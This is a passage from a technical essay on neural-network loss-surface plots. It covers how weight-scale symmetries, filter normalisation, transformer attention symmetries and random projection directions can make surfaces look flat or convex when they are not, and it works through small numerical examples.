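Adding up single-layer results works better for small random noise. If the noise in each layer is independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the cross-layer terms cancel on average. Suppose each weight in the two-weight network moves up or down by 0.1 at random. The four possible losses are 0.0441, 0.0361, 0.0001 and 0.0001. Their average is 0.0201, and adding the single-layer results gives 0.02. Single-layer surfaces, averaged over enough random directions, can therefore estimate the average-case sharpness of the whole network. They cannot predict the damage from one particular disturbance, which in this example could be about twice the average or almost zero.

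The terms may not cancel when something coordinates the shifts across layers. Further training does this, because a single gradient moves all the weights at once, and so does a worst-case search such as SAM's. Testing claims about these shifts requires perturbing all the layers together. Recording the loss for each layer's part of the shift is also useful. If the joint shift raises the loss by far more than the separate shifts do in total, the layers are making one another's errors worse, and protecting only the steepest layer may not be enough.

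## Why weight scale can make a surface look flat

Two networks can compute the same function with weights of very different sizes, and their loss surfaces then look different. This is the main difficulty for premise 2, which requires equal distances on two plots to mean equal disturbances.

### One function, many surfaces

Goodfellow and colleagues' two-weight network outputs w₁w₂x and has the loss (1 − w₁w₂)². The output depends only on the product of the weights for a given x, so (10, 0.1) gives the same output as (1, 1). At any solution, the curvature is 2w₂² along w₁ and 2w₁² along w₂.

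| Weights | Curvature, layer 1 alone | Curvature, layer 2 alone | Largest curvature, both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0.02 | 200 | 200.02 |

The two single-layer plots are identical at (1, 1), but at (10, 0.1) layer 2 looks 10,000 times as sharp as layer 1. Lee's comparison of layers used directions of length 1, so weight scale could have influenced it in the same way.

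Larger networks have this freedom too if they use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common non-linear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z). Multiplying one layer's weights by α therefore multiplies its outputs by α, and dividing the next layer's weights by α cancels the change. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives a version in which each hidden neuron has its own factor for rescaling its incoming and outgoing weights.

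On a single-layer plot with directions of fixed length, rescaling changes the zoom. Moving the enlarged layer by *a* units has the same effect as moving the original layer by *a*/α units. With α = 10, a plot from −20 to 20 shows what the original plot showed from −2 to 2.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this symmetry to challenge the idea that flat solutions generalise better. Multiplying one layer by α and dividing the next by α divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the next layer's block by α². The cross-layer block stays the same. They prove that every minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose largest curvature is as large as we like. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many curvatures at once. The sharp minimum generalises as well as the original because it makes the same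 predictions.

Worst-case sharpness has a similar problem. Dinh and colleagues shrink a layer until its norm equals the largest permitted shift, so that a shift of that size can set all the layer's weights to zero. In the two-weight network, a shift of length 0.1 from (10, 0.1) can set w₂ to zero and raise the loss from 0 to 1. The worst shift of that length from (1, 1) raises it to only about 0.02.

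An older definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays low. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is zero, so we can't use it to rank those minima. In the two-weight network, for example, the region is a strip along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 that gets narrower but never ends, and its area is infinite.

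Rescaling can make the whole two-weight network look much sharper than it does at (1, 1), but not flatter, because its largest curvature, 2(w₁² + w₂²), never falls below 4 at a solution. The curvature of a single layer, however, approaches zero as the other layer's weight shrinks, so false flatness is a bigger risk in single-layer plots.

Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar counterexample for a measure that searches for the worst point within a random subspace, and this measure is closer to what a loss surface shows. But random planes are not reliable either, because rescaling can also make the average curvature over random directions of length 1 as large as we like.

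### Weight decay reverses a comparison

Dinh and colleagues constructed their equivalent networks on purpose, but Li and colleagues found that ordinary training settings can also create misleading differences in scale. They trained VGG-9, a nine-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10 twice for the same number of epochs, once with 128 images per training step and once with 8,192, or about 16% of the training set. They then plotted the loss along the straight line between the two solutions.

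The small-batch solution was in a wide valley and the large-batch solution in a narrow one. This fitted the common view that small batches find flat solutions, which generalise better. Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights a little at every step, and the large-batch solution looked considerably flatter than the small-batch one. Small batches gave lower test error in both experiments, even though the apparent sharpness had reversed.

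In both experiments, one network looked sharper than the other because its weights were smaller. Batch size affected the weights by changing the number of training steps. One epoch takes about 390 steps with batches of 128 but only six or seven with batches of 8,192. Without weight decay, weights grow steadily during training, so the small-batch network, which took more steps, ended with larger weights. With weight decay, more steps mean more shrinking, so the small-batch network ended with smaller weights.

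Batch normalisation cancels these differences in size, so they do not affect the network's predictions. In a plain ReLU network, another layer would have to compensate for them.

A 56-layer residual network gave similarly conflicting plots. Without weight decay, it misclassified 8.26% of test images after training with small batches and 13.93% after training with large ones.

### How filter normalisation works

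Li and colleagues' solution is to measure each shift relative to the weights it changes. They draw a random direction and then rescale it filter by filter:

dᵢⱼ ← (dᵢⱼ / ‖dᵢⱼ‖) · ‖wᵢⱼ‖

Here wᵢⱼ is filter j in layer i of the trained network, and dᵢⱼ is the part of the direction that shifts this filter. After the rescaling, the two have the same norm, so a step of a = 0.1 moves every filter by 10% of its norm.

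In the two-weight network, each filter is a single weight, so at (10, 0.1) the normalised direction has length 10 for layer 1 and 0.1 for layer 2. The curvature along a direction is proportional to the square of its length, so it becomes 10² × 0.02 = 2 for layer 1 and 0.1² × 200 = 2 for layer 2, the same as at (1, 1).

The same holds for a larger ReLU network if we multiply a whole layer by α and divide the next layer by α. Each filter and its normalised direction change by the same factor, so the network computes the same function at every grid point as before.

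When Li and colleagues redrew the VGG-9 plots with filter-normalised random directions, the differences in sharpness became much smaller. The large-batch solutions now looked slightly sharper, both with and without weight decay, which matched their higher test error. Random directions alone do not explain this match, because without normalisation they still showed no consistent relation between sharpness and test error.

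However, Li and colleagues also use the match between flatness in these plots and low test error to argue that filter normalisation captures the natural scale of the surface. Using the same plots as independent evidence that flat solutions generalise better would therefore be circular. The match also concerns only generalisation, so it doesn't show whether the normalised distance is right for damaged weights or further training.

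A simpler alternative scales each layer's part of the direction as a whole:

dᵢ ← (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖wᵢ‖

Li and colleagues call this layer normalisation, which is also the name of an unrelated network component. They found it less accurate. In one comparison of VGG-9 solutions, the network with the flatter layer-normalised plot generalised worse.

A likely reason is that filters in the same layer can differ in size. Suppose a layer has two filters with the same number of weights, one with norm 10 and the other with norm 0.1. Layer normalisation scales a random direction to a total length of about 10, and each filter's part of it has a length of roughly 7. At a = 0.1, each filter then moves by about 0.7, which is 7% of the large filter's norm but seven times the small filter's norm. Filter normalisation would move each by 10% of its own norm. If batch normalisation follows the layer, the sizes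 of the filters don't affect the predictions, but the layer-normalised surface would still mainly show the damage to the small filter.

### What filter normalisation does not remove

Filter normalisation does not fully remove the neuron-by-neuron version of the ReLU symmetry. Suppose two hidden neurons each output 1, and an output neuron with weights (1, 1) adds them to give the correct answer, 2. Multiplying the first hidden neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the hidden outputs to 10 and 1 and the output neuron's weights to (0.1, 1), but the answer is still 2.

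The norm of the output neuron's weights has fallen from 1.41 to 1.00, so its normalised direction is slightly shorter. But any shift in the weight whose value is 0.1 now changes the network's output ten times as much. With squared loss, the average rise in loss at a = 1 over random directions in this layer goes from 2 to 51, although the network still computes the same function.

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) illustrates the problem with a two-layer ReLU network of 128 hidden neurons trained on MNIST. One plot shows the loss along filter-normalised random directions, and another shows it with the freedom to rescale neurons removed. Multiplying each entry of a direction by the size of the matching weight would also remove this freedom, but weights near zero would barely move.

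The scale of the output layer's weights causes a different problem. Multiplying them all by 5 multiplies every score by 5, which makes the network more confident but doesn't change the label it gives any input.

For a classifier with two classes, the logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The margin m measures how strongly the score favours the correct class, and it is negative if the label is wrong. Suppose the output layer has a single weight. A filter-normalised step then changes the margin from m to m(1 + a), and the curvature at the centre is

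m² · e⁻ᵐ / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)²

The curvature at the centre is 0.42 for a margin of 2 and 0.0045 for a margin of 10. Multiplying the output weight by 5 therefore makes the centre about 93 times flatter, even though the plot uses relative distances.

| Step a | Loss, margin 2 at centre | Loss, margin 10 at centre | Label in both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.00005 | Correct |
| −0.5 | 0.313 | 0.007 | Correct |
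| −1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | Tied |
| −2 | 2.13 | 10.0 | Wrong |

The confident network has the flatter centre, but its loss rises much higher once it predicts the wrong label. Both networks first make a mistake at the same relative shift. More generally, scaling the output layer does not change any predicted label on a filter-normalised surface, so it does not affect a plot of accuracy. Longer training can produce the same difference in confidence, because the loss on a correctly classified example keeps falling as its margin grows.

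Classifiers with more than two classes usually end in a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Each class has its own row of weights in the last layer. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the scores by the same amount. The softmax cancels this shift, so the probabilities stay the same, but the norms of the rows, which are this layer's filters, can change a lot.

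Suppose two classes have the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with norm 1. Adding (0, 10) to both gives (1, 10) and (−1, 10), each with norm 10.05. Filter normalisation then makes the directions 10.05 times as long, so the curvature at the centre is 101 times as large. With directions of fixed length, the surface would not change, because the added vector cancels at every grid point. The dependence on scale in this case therefore comes from filter normalisation. Subtracting the average row from every row first avoids it. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that this subtraction gives the equivalent layer with the smallest norm.

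### Symmetries in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have further symmetries. Their normalisation layers can cancel the scale of earlier weights, much as batch normalisation does. A normalisation layer's learned scales also multiply the inputs of the next matrix, so we can double one scale and halve the matching column of that matrix without changing the function. Halving the column changes one entry in each filter, so filter normalisation does not correct for it exactly.

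Attention has a larger symmetry. An attention layer decides how much one position in a text should draw on another by computing a score. It multiplies the vectors at the two positions, xᵢ and xⱼ, by a query matrix and a key matrix and takes the dot product of the results:

xᵢᵀ · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · xⱼ

W_Q and W_K affect the attention score only through their product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix S, replacing W_Q with W_Q S and W_K with W_K S⁻ᵀ, where S⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of S, leaves this product unchanged. *Intrinsic Interaction Geometry Controls the Low-Rank Complexity of Softmax Attention* (2026) shows that such a replacement can make a measure based on the sizes of queries and keys grow without limit while attention stays the same.

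Filter normalisation works when S only stretches individual columns, since each column holds the weights of one neuron. It fails when S mixes columns. Suppose W_Q and W_K are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and S has the rows (1, 10) and (0, 1). The new query matrix equals S, and the new key matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (−10, 1). Their product W_Q W_Kᵀ is still the identity. But the average squared change in this product from a filter-normalised step in the query matrix is now 101 times as large as before.

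Some model designs, such as those with rotary position encoding, have less of this freedom. Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions in the text. According to *The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026), the only rotations that then leave attention unchanged are those that act separately within each pair of coordinates. Correcting a surface for symmetry therefore requires knowing the model's design.

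da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue that these symmetries explain why earlier work found only a weak correlation between flatness and generalisation in transformers. Adaptive sharpness, which scales shifts to the size of the weights, corrects for some rescalings but not for the mixing of queries and keys. Their alternative, geodesic sharpness, treats all equivalent weight settings as a single point. It searches for high loss along the shortest paths between these points, which are usually curved in the original weight space.

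In the two-weight network, settings with the same product p = w₁w₂ are equivalent. Treating them as one point makes the loss a function of p alone, (1 − p)². Its curvature with respect to p at the solution is 2, whether the weights are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1).

For large vision transformers and language models, da Silva and colleagues report that their measure correlates more strongly with generalisation than any earlier measure they know of. They found that the curved terms in its paths were crucial to the improvement; approximating the paths with straight lines gives the older adaptive measures. This is a reason for caution about ordinary loss surfaces, which use straight lines.

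Other evidence suggests that uncorrected sharpness is an unreliable guide to generalisation. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found a strong negative correlation between sharpness and the generalisation gap in GPT-2 language models trained with the AdamW optimiser, so sharper models tended to have smaller gaps. Symmetry could contribute to this result, but the experiments don't isolate it from other effects of training.

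Some researchers restrict the weights or add a second measurement instead. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) studies training in which the columns of the query and key matrices must be perpendicular and have length 1. This fixes their scale but only helps with models trained that way. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses bounds on generalisation error that combine sharpness with the norm of the weights. Simple rescalings that lower one often raise the other, so the combination is harder to manipulate than sharpness alone.

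Removing the symmetries does not determine how to measure distance or how large a memory fault will be. Miyagawa defines flatness as the sum of the curvatures on the space of distinct functions, but this definition assumes that a way to measure distance in that space has already been chosen.

### When absolute distance is right

Li and colleagues call the visible difference between the loss surfaces of a small-weight network and its large-weight equivalent an artefact. This is correct if the question is generalisation or robustness to altered inputs, because equivalent networks give the same answer to every image, including every manipulated one. Any difference between their surfaces is therefore misleading about both properties.

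Equivalent networks can, however, respond differently to damage to their weights. Dinh and colleagues note that flatness is supposed to help a network tolerate low-precision arithmetic and noise in its weights. Noise of a fixed size does more harm to small weights. We can see this by moving each weight of the two-weight network up or down at random and averaging the loss over the four possible results.

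| Random change to each weight | Average loss from (1, 1) | Average loss from (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Up or down by 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Up or down by 10% of its size | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The unnormalised plot correctly shows (10, 0.1) as sharper under the fixed change of 0.1, a real weakness that filter normalisation would hide. Under the 10% change, the filter-normalised plot is correct, and the unnormalised plot would suggest a weakness that doesn't exist.

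Real hardware produces both kinds of error. Floating-point formats keep a roughly fixed number of significant digits, so their rounding errors grow with the size of each weight. Formats with evenly spaced levels produce errors of a fixed maximum size, but engineers often choose the spacing to fit the largest weight in a layer or filter. In that case, larger weights also bring larger errors, and the apparent gain in robustness disappears. Bit errors can be very small or very large, depending on which bit flips.

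The case for absolute distance is therefore strongest when the noise level does not depend on the weights. If it does, the axes should be scaled by the same rule as the noise. Either way, reporting the filter norms beside the plot would let readers convert between relative and absolute shifts.

Further training follows neither rule exactly. In a ReLU network, multiplying a layer's weights by α divides that layer's gradient by α. Plain gradient descent therefore takes smaller steps when the weights are larger, so training can move equivalent networks towards different functions.

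The axes also have to represent the numbers that the disturbance changes. *Orthogonal Over-Parameterized Training* infers better robustness by comparing surfaces with different kinds of axes. The standard network's axes represent changes to the neurons' weights. The new method keeps random neuron weights fixed and multiplies them by a trained orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the weights but not change their length. Its axes represent changes to the numbers from which the program computes this matrix.

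If the program makes the matrix orthogonal again after each shift, each neuron's weight vector has the same length everywhere on that surface. With Gram-Schmidt, multiplying the underlying numbers by 10 would not change the matrix, but a shift of the same size would then change it less, so the scale of these numbers could also make the surface look flat. After training, one can multiply the matrix into the neuron weights and store only the result. A memory fault would then change those stored weights, so a fair comparison would shift the neuron weights of both networks.

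## What counts as smooth, and what two directions leave out

Premise 1 is that the plotted plane represents the neighbourhood that matters. Testing it requires a definition of "smooth", because people use the word for several properties that need not occur together.

### Smooth, flat, convex and low

A surface is smooth if the loss has no abrupt changes, flat if it rises little, convex if it never bends downwards, and low if the loss at the centre is small. The table compares four possible losses along a line from a = −1 to a = 1.

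| Loss at a | Smooth | Flat | Convex | Low at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 everywhere | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.1 + 50a² | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1, jumping to 0.12 above a = 0.5 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.1 + 0.01 · sin²(10a) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A network that gives the same output for every input would produce the first row. Suppose a ten-class classifier has a ReLU layer in which every neuron's sum is far below zero for every image. The layer then outputs only zeros, so the class scores don't depend on the image. If the scores are equal, the loss is ln(10), or 2.30, and the accuracy is 10%. Moderate shifts of this layer's weights keep the sums below zero, so its single-layer surface is a level plane.

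This surface is perfectly smooth, flat and convex, but the network performs no better than guessing. It even counts as robust to damaged weights, because damaging them doesn't make it perform worse. A flat surface is therefore a good sign only if the loss at its centre is low, so a plot should include that loss and preferably the accuracy too.

Theorists use stricter definitions. In calculus, a smooth function has derivatives of every order, and the loss of a ReLU network fails this test because its slope can change suddenly when a neuron switches on. In optimisation theory, a loss is smooth if its gradient changes at a limited rate. This limits the curvature in every direction, which is a much stronger claim than the absence of visible bumps on two axes.

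"Smooth" and "rough" can also mean different things at different scales, as Xie and colleagues note. Memmesheimer and Klos (2026) give an extreme example in *Quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons exhibit less fragmented loss landscapes*. They trained spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses, to recognise spoken digits. In the most widely used neuron model, a tiny change in a weight can make a pulse appear or vanish, which makes the loss jump.

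The loss of these networks changed gradually when averaged over 1,000 recordings and plotted at a coarse scale. At a finer scale, the loss for one recording had plateaus separated by jumps. Averaging made the jumps smaller but did not remove them. A second neuron model, in which pulses cannot vanish mid-recording, had no jumps in its loss.

Memmesheimer and Klos also measured the effect on training. Training steps that should have lowered the loss according to the gradient did so in 90% of cases with the second model, but in only 75% with the best network of the standard model. The second model was also more accurate, at 90.1% against 79.2%. Ordinary networks have a continuous loss, without jumps of this kind, but a coarse grid and a large sample can hide steep changes in them too.

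A finer grid helps to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. We can take the largest difference in loss between neighbouring grid points and divide it by the distance between them. If we keep halving the grid spacing, this ratio settles for a steep slope but doubles each time for a jump.

### How the axes change the picture

Plotting software usually fits the vertical range to the data, so the curves 0.001a² and 1,000a² look identical over the same horizontal range. Only the numbers on the vertical axis show that the second is a million times as steep. Two bowls plotted side by side can therefore be compared by eye only if they have the same vertical range and comparable horizontal steps.

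A logarithmic scale can make a gentle bowl look sharp. If the loss is 0.0001 + a², for example, a linear scale shows only 1% of the rise between a = 0 and a = 1 happening by a = 0.1, so the centre looks flat. A logarithmic scale shows half of the rise happening by then, from 0.0001 to about 0.01, so the centre looks like a narrow pit. The pit looks deeper when the loss at the centre is lower, so networks that fit their training data very well can look especially sharp.

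Roughness at losses far above the loss at the centre can be irrelevant. Li, Li and Zhan re-examined the chaotic surfaces of deep networks without skip connections. Their 110-layer version was only 10.09% accurate on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so the plot was centred on a network that had learned almost nothing. The 56-layer version reached 87.01%, and nearly all the chaos on its surface was at losses higher than random guessing would give. They conclude that chaotic surfaces seem to appear only around poorly trained networks or in regions worse than guessing.

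### Numbers that can replace the picture

Several measurements describe a surface, or the landscape around it, more precisely than visual inspection can. The last column of the table applies them to the three-weight layer with curvatures 100, 1 and 1.

| Measure | Definition | Three-weight layer |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | Length of the gradient at the trained weights | 0 |
| Curvature along a unit direction d | dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian | 12 and 89 along the two plotted directions |
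| Hessian trace | Sum of all the curvatures | 102 |
| Largest eigenvalue | Curvature in the steepest direction | 100 |
| Average-case sharpness | Average rise in loss for a random shift of length r | 17 for r = 1 |
| Worst-case sharpness | Largest rise for any shift of length up to r | 50 for r = 1 |
| Basin width | Distance at which the loss has risen by a set amount | For a rise of 1, from 0.14 to 1.41 depending on direction |

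The slope and the three measures of curvature describe the landscape at a single point. The two kinds of sharpness and the basin width involve a distance, so they can reflect features that the curvature at the centre misses, such as a steep rise in loss a short distance away. Basin width also depends on the choice of direction, and some work on language models distinguishes the basin in most directions from the basin in the worst one. For robustness, defining the width by a drop in accuracy is often more useful than defining it by a rise in loss.

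None of these measures replaces the loss at the centre, because the network with a constant output gets the best possible result on each: zero slope, zero curvature and zero sharpness over a modest range.

Gabdullin adds that the trace and the eigenvalues depend on a network's design and the size of its weights, which makes them unreliable for comparing different networks. He proposes ratios instead, including the size of the most negative eigenvalue divided by the most positive. For LeNet in training mode, this ratio fell from 0.88 before training to 0.0005 afterwards. Such a ratio does not depend on the overall scale of the curvatures, so it also does not measure how steep the landscape is.

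Topological summaries measure how broken up a surface is. Xie and colleagues use a merge tree, which tracks the regions where the loss is below a rising threshold. A region appears at each minimum, and two regions join when the threshold reaches the lowest pass between them. Suppose a surface has minima at losses of 0.1 and 0.6, and the lowest pass between them is at 0.9. The second region appears at 0.6 and joins the first at 0.9, so its persistence is the difference, 0.3. A ripple with a persistence of 0.001 would hardly matter.

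Merge trees do not measure flatness directly, because a steep bowl and a shallow bowl both produce a tree with a single branch. However, they work in more than two dimensions. *Landscaper* (2026) computes them over the steepest Hessian directions, typically up to five at once. Computation grows quickly with dimension. With 40 points per axis, a two-dimensional grid has 1,600 points and a five-dimensional one has about 102 million.

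### What a random direction measures

Most loss surfaces use random directions, and it is possible to work out what such a direction shows on average. Near a minimum, a shift of length r along a unit direction d raises the loss by about ½r² · dᵀHd. Let κ₁, …, κₙ be the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and let d₁, …, dₙ be the components of d along the matching eigenvectors. Then

dᵀHd = κ₁d₁² + κ₂d₂² + … + κₙdₙ²

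Because d has length 1, the squares d₁², …, dₙ² add up to 1. A random direction favours no eigenvector over another, so each square is 1/n on average. The average curvature is therefore

(κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κₙ) / n = tr(H) / n

where tr(H) is the trace. If the gradient isn't exactly zero, it adds a term that is as likely to be negative as positive, so the average rise stays at ½r² · tr(H)/n.

Li, Li and Zhan give the same result for random draws that are not rescaled to length 1. If the entries have variance σ² and the coefficient is λ, the average change in loss is ½λ²σ² · tr(H). This formula has no 1/n because the squared length of such a draw is about nσ², which grows with the size of the network.

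Suppose a network has a million weights. The curvature is 1,000 along one direction and 0.001 along each of the other 999,999. The trace is then about 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000, and the average curvature is about 0.002. A random shift of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.001 on average. A shift of length 1 along the steep direction raises it by 500, about half a million times as much.

A real loss would stop following this quadratic formula long before it reached 500, but the network would fail well before that. If a ten-class classifier starts with almost no loss, a rise of 2.3 brings it to the level of guessing. That rise takes a shift of length 0.07 along the steep direction and about 48 along a typical random direction.

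The average also hides how the curvature is distributed:

| Curvatures of a million weights | Average rise for a random unit shift | Largest rise for a unit shift |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000, the rest 0.001 | 0.001 | 500 |
| One of 100, the rest 0.001 | 0.00055 | 50 |
| All 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The first and last networks have the same average-case sharpness, so their loss surfaces over random directions would be about equally flat on average. This correctly indicates that both networks would usually tolerate a random disturbance, but the surfaces don't show how either would respond to a disturbance that someone chooses or that follows a gradient.

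The same calculation applies to a single-layer surface, with n as the number of weights in the layer and H as the layer's block of the Hessian. Filter normalisation changes the weighting but not the principle. If filter j has norm ‖wⱼ‖ and nⱼ weights, and Hⱼ is its block of the Hessian, the average curvature along a filter-normalised direction is the sum over the filters of

‖wⱼ‖² · tr(Hⱼ) / nⱼ

This is still a sum of averages, so one steep direction within a large filter can disappear just as easily.

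Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) make use of this limitation in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*. They show that the average curvature along unscaled random directions equals the Hessian's trace, so we can estimate the trace from the plots. The usual technique, Hutchinson's method, averages zᵀHz over random vectors z, which requires products with the Hessian. Böttcher and Wheeler instead fit a parabola to the loss along random lines, with coefficients from −0.05 to 0.05. This needs only forward passes, and in their two test functions the estimates converged about as fast as Hutchinson's. A random loss surface is therefore a reasonable way to measure average curvature, provided we average over enough draws and stay close to the centre.

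### Can a convex-looking plot hide a saddle?

Averaging can hide negative curvature as well as steepness. At a saddle point, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. If the positive curvatures add up to more than the negative ones, the loss will curve upwards in most random planes and the saddle will look like a minimum.

Li and colleagues give this caution in their own paper. If a random plot is non-convex, the full landscape must be non-convex too, but a convex-looking plot only means that positive curvatures dominate. They reason that the plot's curvatures are weighted averages of the landscape's curvatures. Böttcher and Wheeler dispute this wording and say that the plot averages the entries of the Hessian instead. The caution holds either way, because the formula for dᵀHd applies to every direction in the plotted plane, so no direction can have negative curvature if all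 the κᵢ are positive.

Böttcher and Wheeler tested how often plots along two random directions fail to show a saddle. One of their functions has about 1,800 dimensions. In 1,000 of them the curvature is 1, and in nearly all the others it is −1. Of 10,000 pairs of random directions, about 0.5% showed a saddle. When they balanced the numbers of positive and negative curvatures, about 25% of the random plots still failed to show the saddle. Averaging the Hessians of the plots in this balanced case gave a surface that looked flat, because the opposite curvatures cancelled. They therefore advise against using flatness on random plots to measure generalisation error.

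Li and colleagues checked whether their plots hid anything important by computing the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, λmin and λmax, at each point on their surfaces and mapping |λmin/λmax|. In the regions that looked convex, the negative eigenvalues were insignificant. For DenseNet, a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers, they were less than 1% of the size of the positive ones over a large part of the plot. Chaotic regions had large negative curvatures.

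This is good evidence that the convex-looking plots did not miss major non-convexity. But the ratio can also be tiny because λmax is huge, so a small ratio doesn't show that the landscape was flat. In the million-weight example, all the curvatures are positive and the ratio is one in a million, yet a short step in the steep direction ruins the network's performance.

In a trained ResNet-56 image classifier with 855,770 weights, Böttcher and Wheeler measured a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 5,007.9 and a smallest of −16.4. The negative eigenvalue is only about 0.3% of the largest in magnitude, so this point would count as convex on Li and colleagues' map. A plot along filter-normalised random directions showed a minimum, but a plot along the eigenvectors for those two eigenvalues showed a saddle.

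Missing the saddle probably matters less for robustness than missing the steepness. The curvature along the steepest direction is 5,007.9, so by the quadratic formula a shift of length 0.03 along it would raise the loss by about 2.3. With 855,770 weights, that direction adds only 5,007.9/855,770, or about 0.006, to the average curvature along a random unit direction.

For a larger network, DenseNet-121, the smallest eigenvalue was −109.1 and the largest 1,937.5, a ratio of about 6% in magnitude. Moving along the direction of negative curvature reduced the training loss to less than a tenth of its value at the centre, a lower point that the random plot had missed. The loss on test images was large there, so the new weights would not have made a better classifier.

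### Bowls everywhere

*Better Loss Landscape Visualization for Deep Neural Networks with Trajectory Information* (Ding, Li and Huang, 2023) shows that loss plots along random filter-normalised directions can look like minima even when the network is far from one. Ding, Li and Huang trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and plotted the surface after 20, 50 and 100 epochs. The centre looked like a local minimum in all three plots, although the network was still improving at epochs 20 and 50. It also looked like a minimum before training, when the gradient gives an obvious way to lower the loss.

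The result was similar on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes. Two of the three untrained networks appeared to be at a local minimum, and the third near one, with no clear direction of descent. A bowl around the centre is therefore not enough to show that training has finished or that the network is robust.

Random planes sometimes show saddles. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) examines small networks trained to solve differential equations. Those in the main plots have two hidden layers of 20 neurons. Across nine combinations of random directions around the untrained weights, some plots showed saddles, while the loss around the solution looked convex and smooth. These networks have far fewer weights, so a random direction overlaps more with any given eigenvector. This may be why the saddles were visible, although the kind of loss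 and the plotted range could also matter.

Li, Li and Zhan searched more systematically for other shapes. Along random directions, nearly all their curves were simple basins. They then looked for directions that would give something else:

- Along the negative gradient, or towards a later version of the same network, the trained weights lay on the side of a valley.
- Towards an independently trained network, the curve had two basins with a barrier between them.
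- Along eigenvectors with negative curvature, the weights could lie on a small peak with lower loss on both sides.
- Combining an eigenvector of positive curvature with one of negative curvature gave a saddle, and combining two of negative curvature gave a surface like the bottom of a wine bottle, with a raised centre.

They also found peaks without computing eigenvectors, by training the direction. Their algorithm starts with a direction of zero and repeatedly changes it to lower the average loss along the line. This worked well for partly trained versions of two networks but was difficult for a MobileNet adapted to recognise birds. As training progressed, the peaks became lower and harder to find, so the simple basin described the nearby loss surface more accurately. The second basin does not disappear with training, because it belongs to a different solution some distance away.

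Random sampling is very unlikely to find these directions. Li, Li and Zhan took the best of 100 random directions, the one closest to the negative gradient, and moved ten times as far along it as along the gradient. The decrease in loss was still negligible.

### Why repeated draws agree

Repeatability, a common defence of random plots, rules out an unusual draw as the explanation for a flat surface, but it does not show that the draws have covered the important directions. Li and colleagues got nearly the same curve from ten draws, and *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* makes a similar check with ten directions.

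The second network in the million-weight table has one curvature of 100, and the rest are 0.001. A random unit shift raises its loss by 0.00055 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.00007, so ten draws would give almost the same result. All ten would miss the direction in which a unit shift raises the loss by 50.

Drawing more random directions helps very slowly. In a network with n weights, k perpendicular random directions contain, on average, a fraction k/n of the squared length of any fixed direction. Ten two-dimensional plots use 20 directions, so in a network with a million weights they contain an average of 0.002% of the steep direction's squared length. Containing half of it would take 500,000 random directions. Different draws agree with each other because each one averages over so many curvatures.

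Gabdullin argues that a real network's loss surfaces over random directions tend to look alike because only a handful of directions would give significantly different results, and those are hard to find at random.

Disagreement between draws is more informative. The first network in the table, with a curvature of 1,000, has an average of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.0007. Variation this large suggests that a few steep directions account for much of the trace. Reporting the spread along with the average therefore gives some warning of hidden steepness, but a small spread does not guarantee that there is none.

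### Choosing other directions

Hessian eigenvectors are the natural choice for finding directions of steep curvature. Writing out the whole Hessian is impractical, since for ResNet-56 it would have about 730 billion entries. Böttcher and Wheeler instead compute only products Hv of the Hessian H with a vector v, by taking the dot product of the gradient with v and differentiating the result. A standard iterative algorithm then uses these products to find the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value.

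Finding the most negative eigenvalue takes a second search. Suppose the first search returns 5,007.9 and the most negative eigenvalue is −16.4. The program subtracts 5,007.9 from every eigenvalue, which turns 5,007.9 into 0 and −16.4 into −5,024.3, now the largest in absolute value. The second search finds −5,024.3, and the program adds 5,007.9 back to get −16.4.

Plots along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues show how much a small shift in the weights can raise the loss, and adding the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue reveals a saddle. But the eigenvectors describe the loss surface at the centre of the plot, so they may not be the worst directions further out. Böttcher and Wheeler also don't apply filter normalisation to them, so the scale of the weights affects both the steepness of the surface and the choice of directions.

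Plots along random directions show almost nothing about the path that training took through the landscape. When Li and colleagues projected the path of SGD onto a random plane, it looked like a tiny random walk, because the plane is nearly perpendicular to the path. They instead subtracted the final weights from the weights saved after each epoch, then applied principal component analysis to find the directions that account for most of the variation. Two of these directions captured between 40% and 90% of the variation in the path.

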